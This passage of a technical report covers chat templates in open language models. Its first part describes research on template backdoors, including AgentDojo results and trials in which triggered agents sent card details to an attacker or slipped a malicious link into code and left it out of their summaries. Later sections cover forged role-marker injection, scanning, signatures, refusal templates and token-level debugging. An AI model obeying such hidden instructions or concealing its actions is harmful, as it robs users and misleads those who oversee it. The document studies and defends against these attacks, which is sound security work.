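The researchers also repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy under attack stayed between 2% and 10% on all four engines, as expected when they all run the same template. The attack fails if the operator specifies a different template at launch, because the altered one in the file never runs.

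### Tests on agents

On AgentDojo, the payload told the agent to carry out the attacker's task as well as the user's. The researchers tested three models:

| Model | Attack success with trigger | User's task completed, original template | User's task completed, altered template without trigger | User's task completed, altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 15.7% |
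| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 54.4% | 51.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2% | 58.2% | 50.8% | 42.7% |

Without the trigger, the agents reached the attacker's goal in at most 0.8% of cases, but all three completed fewer of the user's tasks than with the original template. Fogel and colleagues call this drop negligible. However, the two templates should produce identical prompts when the trigger is absent, and the paper states that repeated runs on the same hardware gave identical outputs, so Qwen3's 7.4-point drop has no clear explanation.

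Qwen3's low attack success rate is also hard to interpret. In about 46% of the failed attacks, the model reasoned only about the user's task. In 28% it ran out of tokens while reasoning, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. The researchers conclude that the low rate isn't a safety property, since the model rarely refused the attacker's instruction. The failures would still have protected users, but an operator can't rely on a model running out of tokens. The comparison with the other two models is also uneven, because their payloads contained ready-made tool calls and Qwen3's didn't.

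The researchers tried the attack on two widely used agent programs. In the first demonstration, a browser agent bought two items from a mock shop. The appearance of a payment form triggered the attack, regardless of the user's wording. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials without a payment form, it sent nothing. The customer, the card and both servers were part of the test.

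Four successes in four trials show that the attack is possible, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to about 40%. According to the paper's reproduction notes, the server loaded the altered template from a separate file, so the demonstration tested what the template does once it is running, not its delivery inside a GGUF.

The other program was OpenHands, an agent that writes software. Five of the ten trials included the trigger. When a developer asked it to prepare an application for release, the agent made the requested improvements but also added a link to the attacker's script. Its summary didn't mention the link. When someone opened the finished application, the script collected login tokens from the browser, including one for the developer's programming environment.

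### BadTemplate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, leave the checking to the model. Their altered template adds the same sentence to the system message every time, telling the model to give a certain answer whenever the input contains the trigger. The two designs have different weaknesses:

| | Fogel and colleagues | *BadTemplate* |
|---|---|---|
| What looks for the trigger | The template | The model |
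| When the payload is in the prompt | Only with the trigger | Always |
| What a single rendered prompt reveals | Nothing, unless it contains the trigger | The whole instruction |
| What success depends on | Whether the model obeys the payload | Whether the model notices the trigger and obeys |

The *BadTemplate* experiments covered six open models and five sets of texts to classify, such as messages that might be spam. The attacker succeeded when the model chose the attacker's category. Some texts really belonged to that category, so even a model without a backdoor would score 50% when there were two categories. With a short word as the trigger, three of the models gave these results:

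| Texts to classify | Expected without attack | Llama 3.1 70B | Phi-3.5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, positive or negative | 50.0% | 99.6% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Text messages, spam or legitimate | 50.0% | 100% | 64.8% | 100% |
| News, 4 topics | 25.0% | 100% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Product reviews, 6 types | 16.7% | 35.6% | 30.7% | 99.8% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 7.1% | 93.9% | 54.7% | 99.9% |

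Phi-3.5-mini chose the attacker's category for opinions slightly less often than an unaffected model would, so the backdoor failed there. When the trigger was a whole sentence, Llama 3.1 70B also fell below the expected rate on product reviews, at 13.3%. Accuracy on texts without a trigger usually changed little, but Mistral Small's accuracy on spam fell from 77.3% to 51.8% when the backdoor used a word as its trigger. An operator could notice a loss of that size in ordinary testing.

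Wang and colleagues also tested three models that they class as closed: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, although DeepSeek publishes the weights of the last one. They couldn't change these models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system message. The high rates show that the models obey such an instruction, but they don't show that an attacker could get it into the templates.

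In a further test on Llama 3.1 70B, the attack worked better from the system message than from the user's message on all five sets of texts. This supports Fogel and colleagues' view that much of a template backdoor's effectiveness comes from the system role.

As a defence, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each altered template contained harmful instructions. They asked five times about each of 40 templates, and GPT-4o recognised the problem in 15 of the 200 answers. It never flagged a clean template. A newer model might do better, but the task is difficult for any judge because an instruction to put certain texts in a certain category looks like an ordinary part of a classification task unless the judge knows what the operator intended.

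### Can defences at the input reach the payload?

Fogel and colleagues call the payload "architecturally unreachable" by defences at the input. This is correct for a filter that checks messages before the engine renders them, because the user's message is harmless and the payload doesn't exist until the template runs. An AgentDojo defence that puts delimiters around tool results had no measurable effect because the payload isn't in a tool result.

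The claim is too broad for defences that change the prompt. The researchers tested three of these on Agent Security Bench, where the payload told the agent to prefer a tool controlled by the attacker. The defences were of the same kinds that Chang and colleagues had tried against forged markers: delimiters, a warning and a repetition of the user's task. The attack success rates were:

| Condition | Mistral 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3 8B |
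|---|---|---|---|
| Original template, no trigger | 1.7% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Altered template with trigger | 83.0% | 33.5% | 15.8% |
| Same, with delimiters | 78.7% | 29.5% | 11.5% |
| Same, with warning | 36.2% | 23.5% | 17.5% |
| Same, with repeated task | 82.0% | 32.5% | 16.3% |

The warning cut the attack's success on Mistral by more than half, so a defence in the prompt can affect the payload. But with the warning, the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks, even without an attack, which makes the defence useless in practice. The other two defences made little difference.

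A filter could also read the prompt after rendering, when the payload is visible. The researchers didn't test this. Such a filter would have to distinguish the attacker's system message from the operator's, which is easy if the operator has a record of what the system message should contain. If the operator also has a trusted copy of the template, running that copy would be simpler.

### Limits on what an agent can do

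An operator can also restrict the agent's actions, which works even if nobody finds the payload. Fogel and colleagues did not test such limits, but their demonstrations show which actions the attacks needed. According to a conference programme from the security organisation OWASP (2026), Fogel and co-author Omer Hofman presented another attack in November 2026, in which an altered template made a coding agent install the attacker's software package.

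| Attack | What the agent had to do | Limit that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of card details | Run a script that contacts an unknown server | No scripts, or a list of permitted servers |
| Installation of a malicious package | Install software from outside | A list of approved packages |
| Malicious link in a web application | Write one extra line of code | Review of the code before release |
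| Wrong answers to factual questions | Only answer | None |

Limits on an agent's actions work best when the attack needs an action that the task doesn't. A shopping agent rarely has to contact a server unrelated to the shop, so the operator can block such requests with little disruption to its work. But a coding agent has to write code, and permission settings can't block malicious lines while allowing useful ones. A reviewer might catch the malicious line, though in the OpenHands trials it came with many legitimate changes. Limits on actions also don't protect a person who believes a wrong answer.

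### Comparing the template with the publisher's

The most direct check for tampering is to extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues published a program that does this by computing a short fingerprint of each template and listing every line that differs. The comparison doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it also reveals payloads that a scanner would miss.

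Checking a template against a reference means reviewing differences that turn out to be harmless, since many people edit templates for good reasons, such as repairing tool calls. Some models also have no reference template. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the software company Splunk, covered about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026 and compared embedded templates with those shown in their repositories. Mismatches were useful for deciding what to examine, but they generally had an innocent explanation, such as a template adapted to a different engine.

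Fogel and colleagues consider the comparison impractical for a whole platform because it would raise too many false alarms. A team that uses a few models would only have to read a few lists of changes. The team can skip the comparison by loading the developer's template at launch, provided that template works in the team's engine.

### Signatures and provenance

A digital signature would let the engine check who produced a template and whether anyone has changed it since. GGUF files currently circulate without signatures or a record of who changed what. According to OWASP, Fogel and Hofman have proposed making the template a separate component that publishers can sign in CycloneDX, a standard for listing the parts of software.

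A signature only helps users who know which signers they trust, because an attacker can sign a malicious template too. But it would handle legitimate edits better than a comparison does, because a volunteer who repairs a template could sign the new version. The proposal requires publishers to sign their templates and engines to check the signatures, so it offers no protection for the files already in circulation.

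### Scanning for suspicious patterns

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face to test its automatic scans, then removed the models. Their screenshot of one, a Phi-4 model, shows a completed scan with no warnings. Wang and colleagues report that the platform did not detect their altered templates either.

The scans missed the backdoors because they look mainly for malware and code execution. JFrog, whose scanner Hugging Face uses, describes extracting the template from a GGUF file and searching it for signs of code execution, which an instruction written in plain English does not contain. The conference abstract therefore goes too far in calling the template the one component that none of the scans check.

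Fogel and colleagues propose scanning for templates that combine a loop over the messages, a condition that checks what the user wrote, and an instruction added to the system message afterwards. Each feature can be legitimate alone, but the three rarely occur together. A scanner should also look for unexpected instructions that don't depend on a condition, like the one in *BadTemplate*.

*c4nary*, a scanner documented on Python's public package index (PyPI), reads a template's structure without running it. Its developer analysed 137,698 templates from Hugging Face and got serious warnings for 28 repositories. Of these, 24 contained code execution attacks and four contained template backdoors, all apparently made for tests or research. The developer reviewed the 28 and found no false alarms. This review doesn't show whether the scanner missed any backdoors, and the developer acknowledges that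 a determined attacker can avoid the scanner's rules.

Hodgkinson also found no malicious templates, and called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". He had narrowed the data to about 50 templates to inspect, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct ones three months later, so the two surveys may have grouped templates very differently. Both large searches suggest that template backdoors were rare on Hugging Face, but they can't rule out a well-hidden one or one in a file shared elsewhere.

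### How the platforms responded

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later the company decided that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability in its system. The company planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future versions. The developer of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, received a report on 20 June and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

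Pillar Security, where Fogel works, made the attack public in July 2025. The paper, published in 2026, still reports no commitment from either company to fix the problem. In November 2026, Fogel and Hofman said the gap in Hugging Face's scans was still open and released their own scanner, which combines fixed rules with a classifier trained on a large collection of templates.

LM Studio's position would be more reasonable if users could easily inspect and judge the templates they are trusting. Most would have to extract the template's code from a file of several gigabytes and read a language they may not know. A platform can scan a template once for everyone who downloads it.

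### Using a template to strengthen refusals

The template's position also makes it useful for defence. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that removes role markers from the user's message and labels the rest as untrusted content. They tested it on seven models with 100 malicious prompts, collected from real attempts to get around safety rules, and 100 ordinary questions. They also tried a system message about safety, alone and with the template. The models refused these shares of the malicious prompts:

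| Model | No addition | System message | Template | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 29% | 39% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84% | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 73% | 70% | 63% |
| Phi-3.1-mini | 63% | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Average | 61% | 67% | 69% | 73% |

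The template and the system message together raised the average refusal rate by about 12 percentage points, but the effect varied by model. The template alone didn't raise Mistral's refusal rate, and Llama refused less often with both than with either one alone. With only 100 malicious prompts per model, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The models refused almost none of the ordinary questions, but those questions came from a reading test about Wikipedia articles, which would miss some side effects. Yang and colleagues found that a template that deletes role markers also damages legitimate messages about those markers.

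## How can a developer see exactly what the model received?

A developer who hosts a model can see the exact token IDs that reached it. Customers of a hosted service can see only what the company shows them, which may be the rendered text or nothing. Inspection tools show one or more of four things: the template's source code, the text it produces from a sample conversation, the token IDs of that text, or the prompt an engine built for an actual request. One of these can be correct while another is wrong. For example, the engine may never load the file that contains a correct template, and correct text can still be converted into the wrong tokens.

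### What each tool shows

Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp all have functions for inspecting prompts. Hugging Face's chat template playground and the community's *Chat Template Editor* do the same on a web page. FriendliAI's *Chat render* documents a rendering service from a company that hosts open models. The main tools are:

| Tool | What the developer supplies | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, `tokenizer.chat_template` | Name of a model | Template source |
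| Transformers, `apply_chat_template` with `tokenize=False` | Messages, tools, settings | Rendered text |
| Chat template playground | Model or template, sample conversation | Template source, rendered text |
| Chat Template Editor | Model repository, sample conversation | Template source, rendered text |
| vLLM, `/tokenize` | Messages or finished text | Token IDs |
| vLLM, `/v1/chat/completions/render` | Complete chat request | Token IDs |
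| vLLM, `return_token_ids` | Real request | Token IDs of the prompt and the reply |
| llama.cpp, `/apply-template` | Messages | Rendered text |
| llama.cpp, `llama-debug` | Finished text | Token IDs |
| FriendliAI, chat render | Messages, tools, template variables | Rendered text |

The two web pages need no installation, but neither runs the template in the engine that will serve the model. The playground uses a JavaScript library, which Xenova updated in *Bump @huggingface/jinja to 0.5.3*. Hugging Face's *@huggingface/jinja* describes the library as a minimal version of Jinja for chat templates. The Chat Template Editor gets its templates from Hugging Face's API. For a repository of GGUF files, the API returns the default template of an arbitrary file, which may not be the file the developer downloaded.

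vLLM can turn messages into token IDs without generating a reply. Its `/tokenize` endpoint applies the template as it would for a real request, according to the answering bot on vLLM's forum in *Tell me about the current status of the tokenize endpoint in vllm*. The endpoint can also return the text of each token, but it doesn't handle images.

vLLM's *Renderer APIs* lists a separate endpoint that renders a complete chat request. It can run on a computer without a graphics processor, as vLLM's *Derenderer APIs* shows. After starting the server with `vllm launch render` and the model's name, a developer can print the IDs like this:

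```
result = httpx.post(
    "http://localhost:8100/v1/chat/completions/render",
    json=chat_request).json()
print(result["token_ids"])
```

The developer can then send the result to a vLLM engine that accepts only tokens. That engine does no rendering, so the model receives the printed IDs. The vLLM project tells operators to give the render server the same template and default variables as the normal server, and warns that mismatched settings can change how vLLM divides a reply into reasoning, answer and tool calls without causing an error.

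In llama.cpp, `/apply-template` returns the prompt as text, which the developer passes to `/tokenize` to get the token IDs. To use the llama-debug program, a developer also has to render the conversation first. Debian's May 2026 manual page, *llama-debug*, lists options for a prompt or a file containing one, but none for a list of messages.

Some models have no template source to inspect. Kimi K3's original release uses a Python program that builds the token sequence directly, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). A developer has to examine the program's output instead.

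### Why the token IDs matter

Decoded text can look the same whether the model received a special token or ordinary tokens that spell it out. For example, Phi-3-mini's assistant marker is a single special token, but six ordinary tokens decode to the same text.

A developer who reads only the decoded prompt can't tell whether a role marker in a user's message is real or just ordinary text that looks like one. Many programs also omit special tokens from decoded text, so the developer sees only the imitation markers.

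Ordinary words can be tokenized in more than one way too. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as the two tokens "H" and "AVING". If a program saves the text and tokenizes it again later, it may get "HAV" and "ING". The text is the same but the token IDs are different, so a saved transcript isn't enough to recover the exact tokens the model read or wrote.

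Tool calls add another source of error. Converting a call into structured data and back can change its spacing. Some engines also repair invalid JSON in the call, so the saved conversation contains a valid call that the model never generated.

Developers can still find many faults by reading the rendered text. The developer who repaired Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM describes token IDs as "the ultimate ground truth" but didn't need them for that repair, because the faults were visible in the rendered text. The prompts ended after the user's message, or contained brackets and quotation marks where there should have been nothing.

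### A debugging procedure

The checks below start with the easiest. Each also makes the next easier to interpret, because comparing tokens is of little use if they came from the wrong template.

A developer should first confirm which template is loaded. In Transformers, they can print `tokenizer.chat_template`. With an inference engine, they should check the startup options, render a short conversation through the engine, and compare the result with the expected template. These checks can reveal an outdated copy, an option that replaces the model's template, or a distributor that supplies a different one.

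In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, an Ollama user reports such a case with Gemma 4. The model's Hugging Face page displayed the full template, but Ollama had received a version only a few lines long, which wrote a system message, a prompt and a response but had no instructions for tools. The user traced the short version to the service through which Hugging Face supplies models to Ollama. Reading the template on the model's page would not have revealed the problem.

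**2. Render a minimal conversation.** One user message is enough. The developer renders it with and without the generation prompt:

```
messages = [{"role": "user",
             "content": "What is the capital of Peru?"}]
for setting in (False, True):
    text = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
        messages, tokenize=False,
        add_generation_prompt=setting)
    print(repr(text))
```

Python's `repr` function makes line breaks in the rendered text visible. In a ChatML-style format, turning on the generation prompt should add only the opening of an assistant message to the end of the text. If the text is the same with the setting on and off, the template may ignore the setting, although some older formats don't need a generation prompt. The rendered text also includes any default system message that the template adds without the developer writing it.

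The generation prompt may contain more than a role marker. *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints*, by mvysny, shows the message "Hi" sent through `/apply-template` on a server running Qwen3.6, and the resulting prompt ends with an opening reasoning tag. A developer who expects an immediate answer can see from this tag why the model reasons first.

**3. Render a conversation with tools and several turns.** Many faults appear only when the template has to write a tool call, a tool result or an earlier reply. The calculator conversation from earlier contains all three. The developer should check that the tool definition, the call and the result are present and that each message has the right role. A short loop can also detect changes to earlier text:

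```
previous = ""
for n in range(2, len(messages) + 1):
    text = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
        messages[:n], tools=tools, tokenize=False)
    print(n, text.startswith(previous))
    previous = text
```

The loop renders the first two messages, then the first three, and so on. It prints `False` whenever a new message changes the rendered text of earlier messages. Qwen3's original template fails this test because it removes reasoning tags as a conversation grows. A change may therefore be intentional, but the developer should know about it.

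llama.cpp's *chat* describes a related problem with the gpt-oss template, which can end an assistant message with either a "return" token or an "end" token. llama.cpp formats a new message by comparing the conversation with and without it, so the earlier part must be the same in both versions. Its developers therefore made the engine replace the "return" token with the "end" token in some prompts. A test with a single user message wouldn't have shown the mismatch.

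**4. A developer can compare the token IDs with a reference,** such as the output of the model developer's own renderer or of Transformers' single call for rendering and tokenizing. This comparison shows differences between tokenizers, including those introduced by converting a model to GGUF, and exposes a duplicated beginning-of-sequence token.

llama.cpp includes a script for this purpose. In the example in its llama.cpp release notes, the original and converted versions of a small Gemma 3 model both turn "Hello, my name is" into these IDs:

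```
2, 9259, 236764, 1041, 1463, 563
```

Before the script existed, developers checked a converted model mainly by comparing its logits (the scores it gives to possible next tokens) with the original's. If the two tokenizers split the prompt differently, the scores would probably differ too, but the developer might not know why. The verification scripts now compare the tokens first. According to its llama.cpp documentation, llama-debug with `--save-logits` saves the prompt and its token IDs along with the scores.

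The official files can also be wrong. Willison's *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* explains why closing markers had appeared at the end of Phi-4's replies. Microsoft had released the model with an error in its tokenizer definition and a smaller one in its template. Comparing a copy with the same errors to the official files would have shown no difference.

**5. The developer can test content that contains marker-like text.** They put a role marker inside a harmless question and count the control tokens in the tokenized prompt. The count should be the same as for the question without the marker. If it is higher, the software has turned message text into a real special token. The test should also include markers for tool calls and reasoning, which a model's developer may not have registered as special.

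This check should use the engine that will serve the model, since another program may encode messages differently. With Kimi K3, for example, vLLM treats text from users and tools as ordinary content, so a typed marker should not add a control token. In llama.cpp, a developer can see both encodings by sending the same text to `/tokenize` with `parse_special` on and then off.

**6. Log the IDs of a real request.** The previous checks use conversations the developer wrote, but the real application may send something else, perhaps because an agent framework added a system message or a proxy deleted a setting. From version 0.10.2, vLLM returns the prompt's token IDs with the reply if the request contains `"return_token_ids": true`. The developer can then render the messages the application was supposed to send and look for the first ID that differs.

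vLLM can also write prompts to its own log with `--enable-log-requests`. At the normal level of detail, vLLM records only the request's ID and parameters. The text and token IDs appear at the DEBUG level, which means the log will also contain users' messages. SGLang 0.5.9 doesn't return token IDs for chat requests, so AWS Labs' *SGLang patches* adds them with a modification to the engine.

Customers of a hosted service can rarely complete all six steps. FriendliAI's service accepts messages, tools and template variables, so it helps with the second and third steps. It returns text without token IDs, so customers can't use it for the fourth and fifth.

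### A model that didn't stop after its answer

A 2024 fault in Llama 3 shows how the checks work together. A user of the program text-generation-webui reported in *tokenizer_config.json and config.json specify wrong EOS token* that the model added the word "assistant" to the end of its messages or kept writing until it reached the token limit. Another user posted the raw output in *Not stopping after first generation*, where the model said goodbye, then repeatedly opened a new assistant message and said goodbye again.

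The evidence leads from the symptom to the cause:

| What the developer examines | What it shows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reply on screen | An answer, the word "assistant", another answer | The program may be hiding special tokens |
| Raw output | An answer, an end-of-turn token, an assistant header, another answer | The model closes its message correctly, then starts a new one |
| Rendered template | An end-of-turn token after each message | The model's closing token matches the template |
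| Stop setting | Only the end-of-text token | The engine doesn't stop at the end of a turn |

The word "assistant" appeared on its own because Llama 3 puts the role name between two header tokens. The program hid the header tokens but displayed the role name, which is ordinary text.

Forgather's *eos and generate stopping* lists 128001 (end of text), 128008 and 128009 (end of turn) as ending tokens for the Llama 3 family. The model was producing 128009, but the engine was checking for 128001.

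*Update generation_config.json* proposed adding the end-of-turn token to the list in that file. Until then, users had to supply both tokens with each request. A member of Meta's Llama organisation on Hugging Face later wrote in *Not stopping after first generation* that a change by the user abhi-db had fixed the fault.

However, a model's files can define the ending token in three places. As Forgather explains, Transformers' generation function uses the one in generation_config.json unless the developer overrides it in the call. It never reads the tokenizer's setting directly. Other programs do, and the person using text-generation-webui solved the problem by changing the ending token in tokenizer_config.json. Correcting only one file could therefore leave the fault in another program.

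The raw output also rules out another cause of the same symptom. If the end-of-turn token had been missing, the developer would have needed to check the template used in training. A model fine-tuned without closing markers, as in the earlier example where a developer deleted `CLOSE`, wouldn't produce the token, so adding a stop token wouldn't help. The model might go on to write the user's next message.

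### Turning the checks into automated tests

A developer can run most of these checks whenever the model, template or engine changes. The tests below use Transformers:

```
def render(messages, **settings):
    return tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
        messages, tokenize=True, return_dict=True,
        **settings)["input_ids"]

def controls(ids):
    return [i for i in ids if i in control_ids]

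plain = [{"role": "user",
          "content": "What does it mean?"}]
marked = [{"role": "user",
           "content": "What does " + marker + " mean?"}]

# The prompt ends by opening an assistant message
prompt = render(plain, add_generation_prompt=True)
assert prompt[-len(opening):] == opening

# Text in a message adds no control tokens
assert controls(render(marked)) == controls(render(plain))

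# The token that closes a reply also stops generation
assert closing_id in stop_ids
```

The developer fills in the values for the model. `control_ids` contains every control token the template uses, `opening` contains the IDs of the generation prompt, and `stop_ids` must come from the settings the engine actually uses. The last test would have caught the Llama 3 fault before anyone ran the model.

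The survey by Yang and colleagues suggests that the second test will fail for most open models with default settings. A team that can't fix this immediately can record it as a known failure. Replacing the `render` function with a call to vLLM's render endpoint lets the same tests check the deployed engine and still run on a machine without a GPU.

Saved-output tests complement these rules by catching changes that nobody anticipated. The change that added `/apply-template` to llama.cpp, *server : add /apply-template endpoint for additional use cases of Minja functionality*, included a test that sends two messages and compares the prompt with an exact expected text. Another program, Debian's *test-chat-template.cpp*, pairs templates with their expected output and allows a separate expected text when the Jinja engine's output differs from that of llama.cpp's built-in formatter. A newer version,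 shown in Debian's copy, can run a directory of templates on a conversation supplied as JSON.

Comparing only saved text won't reveal a change in the tokenizer. *Verification & correctness*, a guide to the Chat Bricks library for formatting training conversations, therefore requires two comparisons. The library's text must match the official template's output byte for byte, and its token IDs must match those of the official prompt. If both match, the library's record of which tokens belong to the assistant should also be correct.

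### What a marker-injection test establishes

The tests above examine the model's input, but Promptfoo, a program for testing applications built on language models, examines the reply. Promptfoo's *Special Token Injection for LLMs* describes how the program generates user messages with forged role markers that appear to end the user's turn and start a system message. The forged message is an instruction to respond with a particular string, which the program then looks for in the reply.

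If the model follows the instruction, the application has a weakness, and the developer has a conversation that reproduces it. But the developer can't tell the cause from the reply alone. The software may have turned the forged markers into special tokens, or the model may have obeyed ordinary text, as Qwen3 8B often did in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues. A reply could also contain the string because the model quoted the suspicious message while refusing it, so someone should read the replies marked as failures.

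Comparing the reply with the token IDs separates these possibilities:

| Did the typed marker become a special token? | Did the model obey? | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The software has an encoding fault, and the attack works |
| Yes | No | The encoding fault is still there, though this attack failed |
| No | Yes | The model obeyed ordinary text, so encoding alone can't fix the problem |
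| No | No | The encoding was correct in this case, and this attack failed |

The failure of one attack is weak evidence that others will fail. Promptfoo's test covers ChatML, an older Llama format, Claude's old speaker labels and two general kinds of tag. It doesn't include Llama 3's header tokens or Gemma 4's turn markers. Models often respond most strongly to their own format, so a developer should add the markers that the deployed template uses.

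The test also puts its forged markers in the user's input, but an attacker targeting an agent is more likely to put them in a web page or another tool result. To cover this, the developer has to place the same text in a tool result and check whether the agent calls a tool the user didn't ask for. The developer needs to run each test several times, because an attack that fails once may succeed the next time.

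## When does inspecting a template mislead?

Inspecting a template misleads when the model's input doesn't come from that template, or when the sample conversation doesn't trigger the relevant part of the template. Some models have no Jinja template, and some engines replace the one in the model's file. Even a correct rendering of a saved conversation may contain different token IDs from the ones the model generated.

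### Models without a Jinja template

DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in late 2025 without a Jinja template. The repository instead has a folder with a Python script and test cases. The script takes a list of messages and a few settings and returns the prompt as text.

QuantTrio's *DeepSeek-V3.2-AWQ*, a compressed copy of the model, reproduces DeepSeek's example. A user says "hello", the model answers "Hello! I am DeepSeek." after some reasoning, and the user asks "1+1=?". With reasoning on, the prompt has 21 tokens:

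| Token IDs | What they stand for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Beginning-of-sequence token |
| 128803, 33310 | User marker, "hello" |
| 128804, 128799 | Assistant marker, closing reasoning tag |
| 19923, 3, 342, 1030, 22651, 4374, 1465, 16 | "Hello! I am DeepSeek." |
| 1 | End-of-sequence token |
| 128803, 19, 13, 19, 127252 | User marker, "1+1=?" |
| 128804, 128798 | Assistant marker, opening reasoning tag |

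The script removed the earlier reasoning and left only its closing tag. A Jinja viewer can't show this because the rule is in the Python code.

Inspecting a template may mislead when the file contains one written for a different version of the model. QuantTrio's copy of DeepSeek V3.2 contains a template borrowed from V3.1, with reasoning off by default, as a stopgap until an official template appears. DeepSeek changed the format of tool calls in V3.2, so a developer who opens this file sees a working template for the wrong version. A user in the thread *Humble request for a stable vLLM/SGLang deployment setup for DeepSeek-V3.2* posted a Jinja conversion of DeepSeek's Python script for formatting prompts, but it kept reasoning off regardless of the setting.

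DeepSeek kept this approach for V4, which NVIDIA dates to April 2026, and for the later V4-Pro-0813. Unsloth, a company that repackages models, includes its own Jinja template with its *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF*. Unsloth compared the template with the official encoder on over 4,000 conversations and found the two equivalent, which is good evidence for conversations like those in the test.

Inference engines also need special code for such models. DarkLight1337 (2025), in *[Frontend] Introduce Renderer for processing chat messages (using ModelConfig)*, gave vLLM separate renderers for Hugging Face templates, Mistral, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 2. vLLM has another encoder for DeepSeek V4. Mistral's tokenizers can turn messages into token IDs without rendering text first. According to vLLM's pull request 37380, the server's logs therefore showed no prompt text for models of this kind.

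For all these models, a developer can run the original encoder on its own test cases and compare the token IDs with those from the deployed engine.

### What a generic viewer misses in Harmony

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a format called Harmony. OpenAI (2025) recommends using its own library, which converts messages directly into token IDs. The format has five roles, which rank in this order when instructions conflict:

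| Role | What it contains |
|---|---|
| System | The model's identity, dates, level of reasoning, built-in tools |
| Developer | The application's instructions and functions |
| User | The user's input |
| Assistant | The model's reasoning, tool calls and answers |
| Tool | Results of tool calls |

The text that most applications call a system prompt therefore belongs in the developer message. Harmony's system message begins with a line that identifies the model as ChatGPT, and OpenAI wants developers to leave that line unchanged.

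Each assistant message also has a channel. The model reasons in "analysis", answers the user in "final", and makes most function calls in "commentary", where it sometimes also tells the user what it is about to do. OpenAI did not train the analysis channel to the same safety standards as the answers and warns developers not to show it to users. A viewer that displays only roles and content would label all these messages "assistant", without distinguishing the model's reasoning from its answers.

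A message can also name a recipient. To call a weather function, the model addresses a message to it. The result comes back addressed to the assistant, with the function's name where the role name normally goes. Someone who searches the prompt for a message with the role "tool" won't find one.

OpenAI's documentation includes the token IDs of a reply to "What is 2 + 2?":

| Token IDs | What they stand for |
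|---|---|
| 200005, 35644, 200008 | Channel marker, "analysis", marker that starts the content |
| 18 ordinary tokens | The reasoning |
| 200007, 200006, 173781 | End of message, start of message, "assistant" |
| 200005, 17196, 200008 | Channel marker, "final", marker that starts the content |
| 8 ordinary tokens | "2 + 2 = 4." |
| 200002 | End of the reply, where the engine stops |

The next prompt doesn't contain this sequence. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the software should drop the reasoning, as with Qwen3, unless the model made a tool call instead of answering. It should also replace the final token, 200002, with the normal end-of-message token, 200007. A developer can check a conversation by rendering it with OpenAI's library and comparing the token IDs, including those for the channels and recipients.

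### When another template runs

The Chat Template Editor may show the template from the wrong GGUF file. Even when it shows the right template, the engine may not use it.

In the Gemma 4 case described earlier, the user who reported the problem found the full template still inside the GGUF file, although Ollama had received a short one. The user also found that Ollama's official version of the model used neither template, because Ollama has a renderer for Gemma 4 in its own code. The prompt format for one model could thus come from three places.

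Ollama can also replace a template when someone imports a GGUF file directly. According to *ggufdoctor*, a program by the GitHub user saad-supernal that checks the templates in these files, Ollama 0.33.2 compares the file's template with 37 known ones by counting how many characters it would have to add, delete or change to turn one into the other. If the closest match needs fewer than 100 changes, Ollama instead uses one of 19 templates of its own, written in a different template language. If someone repairs a known template by changing a few characters, Ollama may therefore never run the repaired version. Most templates are too different from the known ones for this to happen, and Ollama matched only one of the ten in *ggufdoctor*'s collection.

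Inspecting the template can also mislead for programs built on llama.cpp. llama.cpp's server runs the Jinja template, but its library also has an older function that instead applies one of a few formats hard-coded in C++. NobodyWho calls this function a relic from before llama.cpp could run Jinja properly.

The command `ollama show --modelfile` prints the template Ollama has stored, which would have revealed the short Gemma 4 version. It doesn't show what a built-in renderer does. *ggufdoctor* has an option to check this by sending its sample conversations through a running copy of Ollama and reporting any differences from the predicted output.

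### Altered copies and differences between engines

In September 2026 the developer of *ggufdoctor* surveyed the 400 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, with at most two from each publisher. For each repository, the program looked up the original model and rendered both templates on the same ten conversations. It then compared the rendered text instead of the source code, so a template that had only been tidied up didn't count as different.

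Of the 185 repositories the program could compare, 26 (14.1%) produced a different prompt from the original. Weighted by downloads, the share was 26.8%. In 20 of the 26, the difference appeared in a conversation with tools. A different prompt isn't always worse, since some publishers change a template to fix it, and some original developers update theirs after others have copied it.

The other 215 repositories had no usable comparison:

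| Reason | Repositories |
|---|---|
| The publisher named no original model | 71 |
| The original model was no longer on Hugging Face | 59 |
| The model was not a chat model | 41 |
| Users had to accept a licence to see the original | 23 |
| The original had no template | 21 |

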